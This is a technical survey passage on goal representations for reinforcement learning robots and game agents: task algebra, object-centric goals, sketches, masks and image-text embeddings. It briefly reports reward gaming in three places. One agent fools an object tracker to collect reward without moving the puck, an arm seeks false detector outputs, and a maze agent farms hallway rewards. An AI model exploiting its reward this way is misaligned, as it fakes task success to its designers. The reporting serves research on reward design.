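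Weighted sums can't express "and". Suppose the user gives "purple" a weight of w₁ and "square" a weight of w₂. The reward is then w₁ + w₂ for the purple square, w₁ for the purple circle, w₂ for the blue square and zero for the blue circle. For "purple and square", the reward for the purple circle and the blue square should be no higher than for the blue circle. Neither weight can then be positive, so the reward for the purple square can't be higher than for the blue circle either.

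Earlier researchers had approximated "and" by averaging rewards, but Nangue Tasse and colleagues object that this rewards end states that satisfy only one of the two tasks. In the room with four objects, the averaged reward is 2 for the purple square and 1 for the purple circle. If the square is 15 steps away, it is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, while the circle two steps away is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the agent goes to the circle. With the minimum, the circle is worth −0.2, so the agent goes to the square.

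A sum also counts the purple square twice under "purple or square". This doesn't happen when the user adds two single goals, because no state is both of them.

### Which results used images

Touati and Ollivier tested their method in mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pacman. With long enough vectors, it matched methods designed for single goals. Short vectors blurred the goal, and in one maze an agent with vectors of 25 numbers often stopped right next to its target. For combined goals, Touati and Ollivier showed only example paths, in which the agent reached the nearer of two targets or avoided forbidden places.

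In Ms. Pacman, the agent saw the screen as 84-by-84 greyscale images, but its goals were 148 positions given as coordinates, and the backward network took those coordinates as input. The experiment therefore shows that an agent acting from images can pursue weighted sums of positions, but not that adding the vectors of two goal images works.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that the method's predicted values can be wrong by any amount for some rewards, unless its vectors have at least as many entries as there are state-action pairs. In a world with only three states, the original training procedure still hadn't settled on a correct solution after 100,000 steps. Their simpler version learns to predict where the policy that collected the data will lead, then improves on that policy once.

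The simpler version performed better on average across ten groups of tasks. In the two groups that used images, the average score rose from 12 to 14 and from 13 to 16, but these differences were comparable to the variation between runs. The main experiments didn't include combined goals.

More recent systems learn the vectors in different ways. TD-JEPA, for example, learns them by predicting future latent features (*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, 2026). But methods in this family still generally describe a task's reward as a weighted sum of learned features (*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, 2026; *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

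A user can still ask such a system for "purple and square" by defining a reward that is 1 for purple squares and 0 for everything else. The program multiplies each recorded state's vector B by that state's reward and averages the results to get z. This works if the features can represent the reward well enough. However, the user has to apply the "and" when defining the reward, before the program computes z, and something has to identify the purple squares in the recordings.

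### Where the base properties come from

The Boolean task algebra also depends on outside information. The agent learned "blue" because the game gave it a reward whenever it picked up a blue object, and a programmer had already decided which objects counted as blue. The method combines abstractions that someone has taught the agent, but it doesn't obtain them from images.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof's proof makes the objection more precise. Under the exact conditions, a base task adds only a list of which end states count, and nothing to the agent's knowledge of how to reach them. Their method removes the need to learn the base tasks, but someone still has to supply the list.

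On the three-by-three table, for example, the 72 arrangements could be the end states. An agent with the two value functions could then pursue "red is left of blue" by moving to whichever of the 27 acceptable arrangements took the least effort. The user could list the 27 arrangements or build the relation from simpler properties:

(red in column 1 and blue in column 2 or 3) or (red in column 2 and blue in column 3).

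This formula is exact, but someone still has to define each of the column properties, whether through rewards, labels or language.

The list is harder to write for real photographs, because no two match exactly and the user can't label every possible end state in advance. A network trained on the task "square" might recognise a square in a colour it had never seen and give that goal image a high value. The original method's base tasks would then have an advantage over a fixed list, because they would extend the property to new images. Neither paper reports a test with unfamiliar objects.

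## Splitting a goal image into objects: SMORL

The Boolean task algebra can only combine properties that someone has already taught the agent. But a picture of a table seems to come with parts, because it shows separate objects. If a program could divide goal images into objects, a user could take the red block from one picture and the blue block from another, and leave out everything else. *Self-Supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-Centric Representations* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2020) introduced SMORL (self-supervised multi-object reinforcement learning), an early system that learns robot skills by dividing images into objects.

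### From one vector to a set of objects

RIG compresses the whole scene into one latent vector, and nothing in its training stops the positions of two pucks from ending up mixed together in the same numbers. SMORL instead uses an existing object-centric encoder called SCALOR, which produces a separate vector for each object it finds. Each vector has two main parts:

- The "where" part contains the object's position in the image, its size and its depth.
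- The "what" part describes its appearance in four or eight numbers.

SCALOR learns from video of random arm movements, without object labels. It trains much like a variational autoencoder, but its decoder draws the objects one by one, puts each at its given position and adds a background. When the researchers plotted the "what" parts from a scene with three coloured pucks, the pucks and the robot arm each formed a separate cluster.

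### Practising with one object at a time

Unlike in RIG, each practice goal in SMORL concerns a single object:

1. The encoder finds the objects in the first frame, and the program picks one at random, such as the red puck.
2. The program keeps the puck's "what" part and draws a new "where" part from the range of positions in the recordings.
3. After each action, the program looks for the object in the current frame whose "what" part is closest to the goal's. The reward is the negative distance between that object's "where" part and the goal's. If no object looks similar enough, the agent gets a fixed penalty.
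4. The program relabels stored steps much as RIG does, but it changes only the object's target position.

If the red puck is 5 units from its target, the reward is −5, wherever the blue puck and the hand are.

The number of objects can vary, so the policy uses attention, which takes a weighted average over a set. The network scores how well each object matches the goal and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 3 for the red puck, 1 for the arm and 0 for the blue puck give weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the average mostly describes the red puck. The arm matters whatever the goal is, so the two-object version also has attention units that don't depend on the goal. A standard network then chooses an action from the averages and the goal. Removing the goal-dependent attention made the results significantly worse.

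### One subgoal per object

At test time, the user supplies an ordinary goal image and the encoder splits it into objects. The program picks one as a subgoal, runs the policy for a fixed number of steps, then moves to the next object that isn't in place. It cycles through the objects until all are in place or time runs out.

Zadaianchuk and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm and small pucks. In the "push" task, the pucks always started in the same places in front of the arm. In the harder "rearrange" task, they could start anywhere. The measure was the average final distance between the pucks and their targets.

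In the first tests, the agents received exact coordinates instead of images. The baseline was a standard algorithm with hindsight relabelling that took all the coordinates as one list. With two pucks, the baseline did about as well as SMORL. With three or four, SMORL could still rearrange the pucks, but the baseline failed to rearrange any of them, although the researchers had used more than 500 training runs to find good settings for it.

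With images, the researchers tested SMORL on only one and two pucks, so the evidence that it can handle more objects comes from tests where the objects were already perfectly separated. SMORL was about as good as the better of RIG and Skew-Fit at pushing, and significantly better than both at rearranging. After a million steps with two pucks, RIG still showed no progress, while SMORL was still improving. An agent trained with two pucks did about as well with one puck as an agent trained with only one. But SMORL remained significantly worse than the standard algorithm given exact coordinates.

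### Other ways to divide a goal

A goal can also be split into parts that aren't objects. *Discrete Factorial Representations as an Abstraction for Goal Conditioned RL* (Islam, Zang and colleagues, 2022) cuts the latent vector into segments and replaces each with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. Four segments and ten codes, for example, give 10,000 possible goals. The reward can be the fraction of segments whose codes match the goal's, so an agent that matches three of the four gets 0.75.

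This method needs no labels. On pictures of coloured digits with two segments, one segment mostly captured the digit's shape and the other its colour. In a grid maze, an agent using this method practised reaching 8 or 16 positions, then generalised better to four new ones than an agent with ordinary latent vectors. A new goal can be easier to handle if it is made of familiar codes, but this test only used new positions and did not try new pairings of known properties. The number of segments also affected the results. In a puck-pushing task with images, the method failed with 4 segments but improved on the baseline with 8 and 16.

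The conference version is titled *Discrete Compositional Representations as an Abstraction for Goal Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, but Islam and colleagues leave enforcing compositionality to future work, along with finding out how far the codes match real features of the environment. A user who wanted to ignore the blue block would have to know which segments describe it, and there might be none that describe only that block.

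*Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) uses human answers to learn the parts. People compare pairs of images and answer questions such as "In which image is the door opened wider?" One network learns to generate images from latent numbers consistently with these answers, and an encoder learns to recover the numbers from images. Ideally, each number then tracks one factor, such as the door's angle or the brightness. The user also lists the factors that matter, and the reward depends only on those.

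With labels for only 256 or 512 images, this agent learned faster than RIG, Skew-Fit and a version of hindsight experience replay adapted to images. Its advantage was larger in more complex scenes, such as one with three pucks where only the blue one mattered. It also did better than a version of Skew-Fit that received exact values for the factors instead of comparisons. But the test images came from the same distribution as the labelled ones, and the researchers didn't withhold any combinations of factors. So the results are good evidence that the agent can ignore irrelevant changes, but not that it can handle unfamiliar combinations.

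### What the parts can express

If SMORL's encoder worked perfectly on the three-by-three table, it would turn a picture with red top left and blue in the centre into two vectors, one for each object. If the user deleted the blue vector, the goal would become "red top left, blue anywhere", which eight arrangements satisfy. The user could also join the red vector from one picture with the blue vector from another to express the "and" that whole pictures couldn't, though someone would still have to choose which object comes from which picture. Zadaianchuk and colleagues didn't test either operation, since their procedure pursues every object the encoder finds in the goal image.

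Keeping or deleting each block gives 91 possible goals on this table: 72 that fix both blocks, 18 that fix one, and one that fixes neither. "Red is left of blue" isn't among them. Allowing a range of positions for each block wouldn't help, because separate conditions on each block can't express a condition on the pair. To include all 27 correct arrangements, the goal would have to allow red in the first or second column and blue in the second or third, which would also allow the six arrangements with both blocks in the second column.

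The comparisons that Lee and colleagues use might do a little better, because a person could also compare the gap between the blocks in two images. If one latent number tracked that gap, a goal image could specify "blue is one cell to the right of red" without fixing either block's position. They didn't try this, and the goal would still require one particular gap, while a relation like "left of" allows any gap.

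"Any" is also difficult. To ask for "any block in the top left cell", the user would keep the "where" part and delete the "what" part, but SMORL needs the "what" part to select which object to score. A programmer could add a rule that scores every object and keeps the best result, as in the sentence-based agent of Colas and colleagues. "Not" is no easier, since deleting the red block's vector lets the block be anywhere instead of requiring it to be gone.

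*Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, by Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024), describes an experiment in which the goal image contained three cubes of different colours, while the table had twelve, four of each colour. The agent gathered the cubes of each colour around the position of the matching cube in the goal image. The result looks like the goal "all red cubes here", but the user could not ask for "all" instead of "one" or "exactly two". When the goal image contained a cube that wasn't on the table, the agent ignored it and moved the others.

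Even leaving the robot arm out of a reward computed from images took some human help. Haramati, Daniel and Tamar spent five minutes labelling parts of 20 images as relevant or not, and trained a small classifier on these labels.

### Subgoals that undo one another

SMORL's cycle assumes that the agent can move each object without disturbing the others. Haramati, Daniel and Tamar designed a task where this assumption fails. A red cube and a green cube have to go into a corridor one cube wide, with either the red or the green one at the back. If the front cube goes in first, the other can't get past it, and the arm can't pull a cube back out. An agent that receives only one subgoal at a time has no information about which cube should go first.

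Their own agent receives all current objects and all goal objects together. Attention first relates the current objects to one another, which shows whether one is in the way, and then relates them to the goal objects. The researchers also rebuilt SMORL with a newer encoder and several camera views for comparison. These are the success rates when both agents trained on a reward based on true positions:

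| Task | SMORL, coordinates | New agent, coordinates | New agent, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Three cubes | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Three cubes with touching targets | 72% | 96% | 71% |

SMORL did well when the targets were spread out and much worse when they were next to each other. In the corridor, the new agent did much better using images than SMORL did using coordinates.

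The comparison changed when the reward came from images. SMORL succeeded in 84% of trials with two cubes, against 77% for the new agent, but in 51% with three cubes, against 58%. The researchers suggest that a reward for one object is more consistent because it isn't affected when another cube is hidden from a camera.

### When the encoder gets the objects wrong

Dividing an image into objects adds a new source of error. If SMORL's encoder misses a puck in the goal image, SMORL creates no subgoal for it, just as if the user had deliberately deleted the puck, and the agent can stop with that puck in the wrong place. If the encoder merges two pucks, they become one subgoal with one position. Zadaianchuk and colleagues suspect that hidden objects and false detections explain part of the gap between SMORL and the algorithm that is given exact coordinates.

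An agent can also exploit the encoder's mistakes. The first version of SMORL's reward relied on SCALOR's tracking, which gives each object an identity and maintains it across frames. The tracking depends on two objects never being in the same place, but objects can overlap in a camera image. The agent learned to hold its arm directly above a puck until the tracker transferred the puck's identity to the arm. It then got the reward by moving the arm to the target without the puck. The final version therefore matches objects by appearance.

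Unfamiliar colours can also mislead the agent. The newer encoder in the 2024 experiments represented them as the closest colours it knew, so brown became green and orange became yellow. Two different cubes could therefore look the same to the policy, which made the goal ambiguous. With three cubes, success fell from 92% to 55% when the colours were new to both the encoder and the policy, and to 38% when they were new only to the policy. The researchers conclude that the particular combination of colours mattered more than whether the encoder had seen each one.

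### Object-centric goals in 2025 and 2026

Dividing scenes into objects still seems to help robots. *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2025) compared one object-centric method with several that represent the whole image, on simulated tasks with varied colours, shapes and backgrounds. The whole-image methods tended to fail in complex scenes, and the object-centric one helped to overcome this. The robots learned by imitation, so the study doesn't directly test goal images.

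Haramati, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion*, do test them. Their system learns from fixed recordings of a simulated arm that picks up, places and pushes cubes. It splits the current image and the goal image into objects, then generates intermediate goals in the same format:

1. A diffusion model, which produces samples by gradually removing noise, proposes up to 256 possible next arrangements.
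2. The program discards those that the value function rates as out of reach.
3. It keeps the one closest to the final goal, and the policy pursues it for 25 steps before the program generates new ones.

In tests with coordinates, these subgoals moved an average of 1.36 of the three cubes. Subgoals from a generator trained to predict a weighted average of possible next arrangements moved an average of 2.96, so nearly all of them moved all three cubes. With images, the averaging generator often showed the same cube in several places. The diffusion model sometimes duplicated a cube too, usually showing one copy where it was and another where it should go.

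The researchers trained the system on three cubes and then changed the number. The table shows success rates from images, with and without the generated subgoals:

| Number of cubes | With subgoals | Without subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 91.5% |
| 2 | 77.0% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 64.3% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 38.3% | 11.5% |
| 5 | 19.3% | 4.0% |
| 6 | 9.5% | 1.5% |

Two comparison systems that compressed the whole scene into one vector never succeeded with three cubes, which is strong evidence for dividing the scene into objects. But even with exact coordinates, the full system's success rate fell from 82.5% with three cubes to 25.7% with six, so the encoder accounts for only part of the difficulty. The system also stacked three cubes in 43.5% of trials, but the researchers tested stacking only with coordinates.

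Each of these goals specifies a complete arrangement, and an attempt succeeds only if every cube reaches its place. In two tasks, a closed drawer hid a cube in the goal image, so the researchers had to change those tasks to leave the drawer open. Haramati, Qi and colleagues expect that using the method outside simulation will depend on encoders that are better at separating objects without labels.

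## Leaving detail out of the picture: sketches and object masks

SMORL starts from a complete photograph and separates it into objects. A user could instead leave out irrelevant details before giving the agent the goal, by drawing only what matters or marking the relevant object. The goal is still an image, but it doesn't have to look like anything the agent's camera could record.

### Goal pictures from outside the agent's world

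*Perceptual Reward Functions* (Edwards, Isbell and Takanishi, 2016) describes an early system of this kind, which compares pictures by their edges. It crops the current picture and the goal picture to their contents, divides each into cells, and lists the directions of the edges in each cell. The reward is e^(−D), where D is the straight-line distance between the two lists, so a perfect match earns 1. The lists leave out colour and texture, which makes it easier to compare pictures from different sources.

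For the video game Breakout, where the player clears a wall of bricks, the goal image was a black screen made in a paint program. For Flappy Bird, where a bird flies between pipes, it was a small cut-out of the bird in the gap. The program slid this cut-out across the current screen and scored only the part that matched best, so the rest of the screen did not affect the score.

In both games, the agent scored higher than one trained on a reward written for that game, though the comparison agent in Breakout probably had a poorly chosen learning rate. The reward is also always positive and stops when the agent dies, so even a bad similarity measure would have taught the agent to stay alive. Edwards and colleagues therefore checked which screens earned the highest and lowest rewards, and the ranking made sense.

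Another kind of goal image compresses a video into a single picture of movement, in which later movements appear brighter. This shows some of the order of events, which an ordinary goal image leaves out. A video of a person can also set a goal for a simulated robot, because the picture shows the movement without the person's colours and textures.

Edwards, Sood and Isbell (2017), in *Cross-Domain Perceptual Reward Functions*, replaced the edge comparison with a learned one. One network turns the agent's current picture into a vector, another does the same for the goal picture, and the reward R is the inner product of the two vectors. The networks learn from matched pairs, such as a picture of the agent in a green room and a photograph of a hand making the sign for G. Given one matched pair (x, g) and another (x′, g′), training reduces

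max(0, R(x′, g) − R(x, g) + 1) + max(0, R(x, g′) − R(x, g) + 1).

If the matched pair scores 3 and the two mismatches score 2.5 and 1, the first term is 0.5 and the second is 0. Training adjusts the networks until the matched pair scores at least 1 higher than both mismatches.

The agent had to find a room of a given colour in randomly generated mazes, so the sign for G meant the green room wherever it was. One picture therefore stood for a property that many states share. This abstraction came from the training pairs, which a program had matched by colour. The goal could also be a spectrogram (a picture of sound) of someone saying "Go to the green room". Each new kind of goal picture needed its own pairs and its own trained networks.

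On unfamiliar examples, the hand-sign reward was highest for the correct goal 98% of the time. But agents trained on this reward in two mazes did well in only one. Edwards and colleagues suspect that the agent in the other maze collected the smaller rewards that the network gave in the hallways instead of reaching the goal. They recommend adding random states to the training data, since ranking goal pictures correctly doesn't guarantee sensible rewards along the way.

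### How RT-Sketch learned from drawings

In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) trained a robot to arrange objects to match a line drawing of the desired scene. They used imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy recorded actions, because they found it hard to define a reward for how well a scene matches a sketch.

They had about 80,000 recordings of people steering a robot through kitchen and office tasks, but no drawings to go with them. Drawing that many by hand would have been impractical, so they trained a network to turn photographs into sketches:

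1. They started with a network that other researchers had trained on 1,000 internet pictures, each with five outline drawings by different people.
2. They took the final frame from 500 robot recordings and traced it in black on a white background. They included the tabletop, the drawers and the relevant objects, and left out the robot arm.
3. They continued training the network on these 500 pairs. A second network learned to tell generated sketches from human ones, and the first learned to fool it while keeping its lines close to the human drawing.
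4. The finished network sketched the final frame of each recording, and this sketch became the recording's goal.

The last step is hindsight relabelling with a drawing in place of the photograph. In the original training on internet pictures, the penalty for misplaced lines counted only the closest of the five human drawings, so the network could draw a scene in any one valid way.

The policy is a modified version of RT-1, an earlier system that follows written instructions. The researchers removed the sentence input and gave the network the goal picture along with the last six camera frames. They trained it to imitate the actions in the recordings. For each recording, they chose the goal picture at random from a plain sketch, a coloured sketch, an automatic edge drawing and the original photograph, so that the policy would learn to handle different amounts of detail.

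They could also have left an existing goal-image policy unchanged and converted the user's sketch into a photograph. They decided against this because an image generator might add objects that aren't there or produce a picture that doesn't match the style of the robot's camera images.

### Sketches against photographs and sentences

Sundaresan and colleagues compared RT-Sketch with RT-1 and with an otherwise identical policy that received a goal photograph. They tested six skills on a physical robot, with 15 scenes for each. The table shows how far the objects ended up from their places in the goal photograph, in pixels, so lower is better:

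| Task | Sentence | Sketch | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 5.4 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Take an object from a drawer | 5.7 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Open a drawer | 4.5 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Close a drawer | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Knock a can over | 7.4 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Stand a can upright | 7.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Move an object, with distractors | – | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| Ambiguous instructions | 8.0 | 4.5 | – |

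On the six ordinary skills, the sketch and photograph policies were about equally accurate, and most of the differences were small compared with the variation between trials. People who watched videos of the attempts also gave all three policies similar ratings on most skills.

The exception was standing a can upright. The sketch policy usually put the can in the right place but left it on its side. Its pixel error was still low because that metric measures only the position of the can's centre. The photograph policy made the same mistake. The sentence policy stood the can up, but often in the wrong place. The goal pictures showed the can upright, so the visual policies failed to use information they had been given.

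The sketch policy had a clear advantage when the researchers added five to nine irrelevant objects to the scene. The photograph policy often picked up the wrong object, put it down and picked it up again. It retried excessively in 67% of its attempts, compared with 13% for the sketch policy. Even without distractors, the photograph policy retried too much in 33% of attempts to move one object near another, compared with 6% for the sketch policy. The researchers attribute this to the photograph policy trying to match every pixel, which is a case of over-specification. Some of the retries knocked objects off the table or undid earlier progress.

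One test used ambiguous instructions, such as "move apple near orange" when there were several oranges on the table. Raters scored the sketch policy 2.39 times as high as the sentence policy for doing the right task and 2.79 times as high for putting things in the right place. This comparison partly reflects the limits of RT-1, whose training instructions didn't include phrases like "left apple". A policy that handled language better could follow a clearer instruction. Other goals in this test, such as "complete the rainbow", would take a much longer sentence to specify, while a drawing shows the intended arrangement directly.

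An earlier study found that photographs were better goals than sketches, but it didn't train a policy on sketches. RT-Sketch suggests that an agent can benefit from missing detail if it learns from goals that leave out the same kind of detail.

### What a drawing can leave out

A person who draws a goal for RT-Sketch can omit colour, texture, shadows, the robot arm and any object that doesn't matter. The drawing must include the edges of the table, the drawer handles and the outlines of the relevant objects. Sundaresan and colleagues also assume that it contains no written notes, scribbles or objects missing from the corresponding photograph.

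Leaving out colour can make a goal more general. In one test scene, the sketch showed a fruit next to other fruit, and the robot could satisfy it by moving any of several fruits on the table, whereas a photograph would have specified which one. But if colour matters, leaving it out makes the goal ambiguous. On the three-by-three table, a plain outline of two blocks fits two arrangements because it doesn't show which block is red.

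A coloured sketch avoids this, and the user can still leave a block out. If the policy treats a missing block as unimportant, as the distractor tests suggest, leaving it out has the same effect as deleting one of SMORL's object vectors. Sketches can then express the same 91 goals, and "red is left of blue" is still not one of them. A line drawing also specifies each object's size and orientation.

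Sketches do allow a simple form of "and". One drawing could show only the red block in the top left cell, and another only the blue block in the bottom right. Laying one over the other gives a valid drawing of both goals, though the researchers didn't test this.

It is less certain how freely people can draw. For the main tests, an annotator traced the sketches over the goal photograph, so somebody had already arranged the scene by hand. Tracings by six other people worked about as well, judging by ratings of 30 sketches. Free-hand drawings made beside the photograph raised the error in moving objects from 3.5 to 7.2 pixels, and the robot sometimes opened the wrong drawer because the proportions were off, though there were only five free-hand trials per skill. Extra detail from colour and automatic edge drawings reduced the error in moving objects by less than 0.2 pixels, but reduced the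 error with drawers from 3.3 to 2.1.

### Marking the target with a mask

An object mask is a black-and-white image the same size as the camera frame, with white pixels where the target is and black everywhere else. It leaves out even more detail than a sketch. In *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a robot such a mask and update it at every step.

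The mask is added to the image's red, green and blue channels as a fourth channel. The policy receives the three latest frames with their masks, plus information about the robot's movement. The white area of the mask is a rectangle around the target, so an apple and a toy duck of the same size produce the same mask. The researchers also tried masks that followed the object's exact shape, but these worked slightly worse.

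The camera sits near the robot's gripper, so the target fills more of the image as the arm approaches. The mask can therefore supply a reward as well as the goal. If H and W are the height and width of the image in pixels, the program first computes

R′ = (number of white pixels) / (H × W),

and then

R_mask = 2 / (1 + e^(−10R′)) − 1.

The second formula makes early progress more noticeable:

| Share of the image inside the rectangle | Reward |
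|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.99 |

The reward rises by 0.41 when the target grows from 1% to 10% of the image, but by only 0.08 when it grows from 30% to 50%. During training, the program also subtracts 1 per step so that the robot doesn't waste time. A camera fixed to the wall would need a different reward, since the target wouldn't grow as the arm approached it.

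### Reaching objects the robot has never seen

Shahriar and colleagues tested the method on two simulated arms with 20 everyday objects. In each training run, they trained on 15 of the objects and held out the other five. Three to five objects lay on the table in each episode, and the program picked one as the target. They repeated the training 11 times per goal format, then tested on all 20 objects.

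The experiment compared the mask with four other goal formats: a stored close-up photograph of the target, a code number for each object, a vector computed from the object's name, and the target's exact position in space. All five versions used the same distance-based reward, so the comparison tested only the goal format. The masks came from the simulator, which stores every object's position.

With masks, the arms came within 10 cm of the target in 99.9% of trials, for both familiar and unfamiliar objects. With exact positions, they did so in 98.9% of trials for familiar objects and 98.8% for unfamiliar ones. They learned poorly with the other three formats. When the researchers replaced the distance-based reward with the mask reward, performance was similar and training was more stable, though the program still used the true distance to detect when the arm had arrived.

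Wang, Bellinger and colleagues (2025), in *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection*, an earlier project by members of the same group, published figures for the weaker formats. Their simulated arm trained with five objects and then tried three new ones. They counted a grasp as successful if one side of the gripper touched the target:

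| Goal given as | Familiar objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| Code number | 13% | 20% |
| Photograph of the object | 62% | 28% |
| Mask | 89% | 90% |

The photograph in these comparisons shows which object to approach but not where it is on the table, so the policy has to learn to recognise the object and find it in the camera image. The mask already identifies the object and marks its location. The results are therefore good evidence for separating recognition from movement, but weaker evidence about goal images that show a whole arrangement.

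A mask works only while the target is in view. In a simulated navigation task with coloured stickers on the walls, the wheeled robot had to turn until the right sticker appeared. It learned fastest with masks, but performed better in the end with exact positions because it could then head for a sticker it couldn't see.

### Combining masks

A mask is a set of pixels, so a program can combine masks with the usual set operations. Shahriar and colleagues didn't try this, but their reward formula lets us predict the result.

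Suppose a user wants the robot to visit an apple and a banana and merges their two masks. From a distance, each rectangle fills 1% of the image, so the reward is about 0.10. If the arm approaches the apple until the apple's rectangle fills 30% of the image and the banana is out of view, the reward rises to 0.91. The merged mask therefore rewards the robot for reaching either fruit and doesn't require it to visit both. For that, the robot would need the two masks one after the other. A policy trained on one rectangle at a time also might not handle two at once.

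The intersection doesn't mean "all of these" either. Two objects in different places share no pixels, so the combined mask is empty. If two rectangles overlap in the camera view, the pixels they share may not mark a sensible place to go. Intersection does work for two descriptions of the same object. The masks for "red things" and "blocks" overlap on red blocks, if both masks are accurate.

For "not", the program could turn white pixels black and black ones white. If the forbidden object fills 1% of the image, the reward is almost exactly 1. If the arm moves so close that the object fills 30%, the reward is still 0.998. The reward changes so little over this range that the robot would have almost no incentive to stay away.

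None of these operations specifies a final arrangement, because a mask only identifies the object to act on. In the pick-up experiment, the goal of lifting the target 30 cm above the table had to be built into the reward function. The researchers added rewards for touching the target with both fingers, raising it and reaching the right height, and they gave the mask reward only when the target was between the gripper's fingers. Nine of 11 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in over 90% of trials, compared with two of 11 for policies with exact positions and a distance-based reward. But a different task with the same apple would need a different reward function.

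A second mask could show where the object should go. On the three-by-three table, with a fixed overhead camera, a program could mark every cell to the left of the blue block and update the mask whenever the blue block moved. A robot that learned to put the red block anywhere in the marked area could achieve "red is left of blue" without aiming for one particular arrangement. If the blue block were in the first column, no cells would be marked, and the robot would have to move the blue block first. However, the relation would come from the rule for drawing the mask, which someone would have to write.

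### Where the mask comes from

Outside a simulator, the robot needs another way to find the target. Shahriar and colleagues use object detectors, networks that take a name such as "pear" and draw a rectangle around the matching object in an image. The policy never receives the name. The policy can approach an unfamiliar object because the detector has already learned from many labelled pictures what the name refers to.

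Tests on physical arms, which began with *General and Efficient Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning using Object-Agnostic Masks* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2025), show how much performance depends on the detector. One arm trained in simulation with perfect masks, then used the Grounding DINO detector on a real table. It came within 15 cm of familiar objects in 96% of 25 trials, and of unfamiliar ones in 92% of trials in each of two sets.

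Another arm learned from scratch on a real table, where the detector also determined its reward. With the detector Detic, it learned to reach its targets in 60,000 steps. It could also follow a plastic banana that someone moved with a stick, although it had trained only on four other objects that stayed still. With another detector, Grounding DINO, it failed to learn the task. This detector often marked the wrong part of the scene, and the arm learned to seek reward from these false detections.

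False detections also affect a policy after training. When Wang and colleagues used Grounding DINO with a policy trained on perfect masks, the arm grasped an unfamiliar object in 82% of trials when the object was alone on the table, but in 67% when there were two others. They attribute the drop to the detector, which had more trouble identifying the target among other objects.

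## Matching pictures with words: goals in a shared embedding space

An agent can take a whole sentence as its goal instead of a mask around a named object. "Put the red block to the left of the blue one" covers all 27 acceptable arrangements on the three-by-three table, and the user doesn't have to photograph, mark or list any of them. The agent's camera produces images, so the agent needs a way to judge whether an image fits a sentence. One solution is to train an image encoder and a sentence encoder together, so that a picture and its description get similar vectors. In this shared embedding space, a goal vector can come from either a picture or a sentence.

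### Instructions as regions of states

In *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019) argue for using language to specify goals because an instruction describes a set of goal states instead of a single state. Sentences also have parts that can be recombined, so an agent that has learned "red ball left of blue ball" and "green ball behind cyan ball" already knows every word in "green ball left of blue ball".

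They tested this in a simulation where an agent pushed five coloured balls around. For each instruction, a small program checked whether the scene satisfied it, and the agent earned a reward of 1 if so. Hindsight relabelling works here too, with statements in place of images. After each push, the training program finds the statements that have just become true and stores the step again with one of them as the instruction.

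### Taking the structure out of the instructions

To test whether it matters that words can be recombined, Jiang and colleagues gave the agent the same instructions as vectors. They trained another network to compress each of 600 instructions into a vector from which it could restore the sentence perfectly, so the vector kept all the information in the sentence but not as a sequence of words.

They compared the two forms on two kinds of new instruction. In one test, they trained the agent on a random 70% of the instructions and held out the rest. In the other, they removed every instruction with "red" in its first half from training, then tested only on those. The table shows how many instructions the agent completed per episode of 100 steps:

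| Test | Sentences | Compressed vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, training instructions | 21.5 | 6.3 |
| Random split, new instructions | 21.5 | 5.8 |
| "Red" removed, training instructions | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| "Red" removed, new instructions | 8.1 | 0.8 |

The agent given sentences handled randomly chosen new instructions as well as familiar ones. It lost about 60% of its performance when "red" appeared in an unfamiliar position, while the agent given compressed vectors lost about 90%.

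Two other formats help explain this. Giving each instruction its own code number worked at least as well as sentences when there were few codes. Performance fell sharply when each instruction had up to 20 interchangeable codes, whereas adding thousands of paraphrases to the sentences made learning faster. Performance with a "bag of words", which records the words in a sentence but not their order, levelled off at about eight instructions per episode. This format gives "red left of blue" and "blue left of red" the same goal.

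The experiment is good evidence that a goal's format matters as well as its information content, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of structure. The sentence encoder was trained alongside the policy, while the compressed vectors came from a network trained only to reproduce sentences. Jiang and colleagues also note that those vectors may have kept some structure.

For longer tasks, a second policy chose from 80 instructions and gave the first policy five steps to follow each one. In one task, the policies earned a reward only when ten relations held at the same time. Together they learned this task and two other arrangement tasks, both from coordinates and from images. An ordinary agent without language learned two of the three from coordinates and none from images. The second policy combines goals by giving instructions one after another, and it has to learn a suitable order.

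Throughout, a program with access to the balls' true properties and positions gave the instructions and checked whether they had been carried out. A system that has only images from a real camera needs another way to connect the words to the pixels.

### How CLIP connects pictures and sentences

The best-known shared embedding space belongs to CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), a model from 2021 that learned from about 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web. Hamm (2026), in *Integrating Symbolic Planning and Continuous Control via Multi-Modal Goal Embeddings*, a master's thesis at RWTH Aachen University, describes the training. Each round goes as follows:

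1. The program takes a batch of N images with their texts.
2. An image encoder turns each image into a vector v, and a text encoder turns each text into a vector t. Both kinds of vector have length 1.
3. The program computes the cosine similarity between every image and every text, N × N numbers in all.
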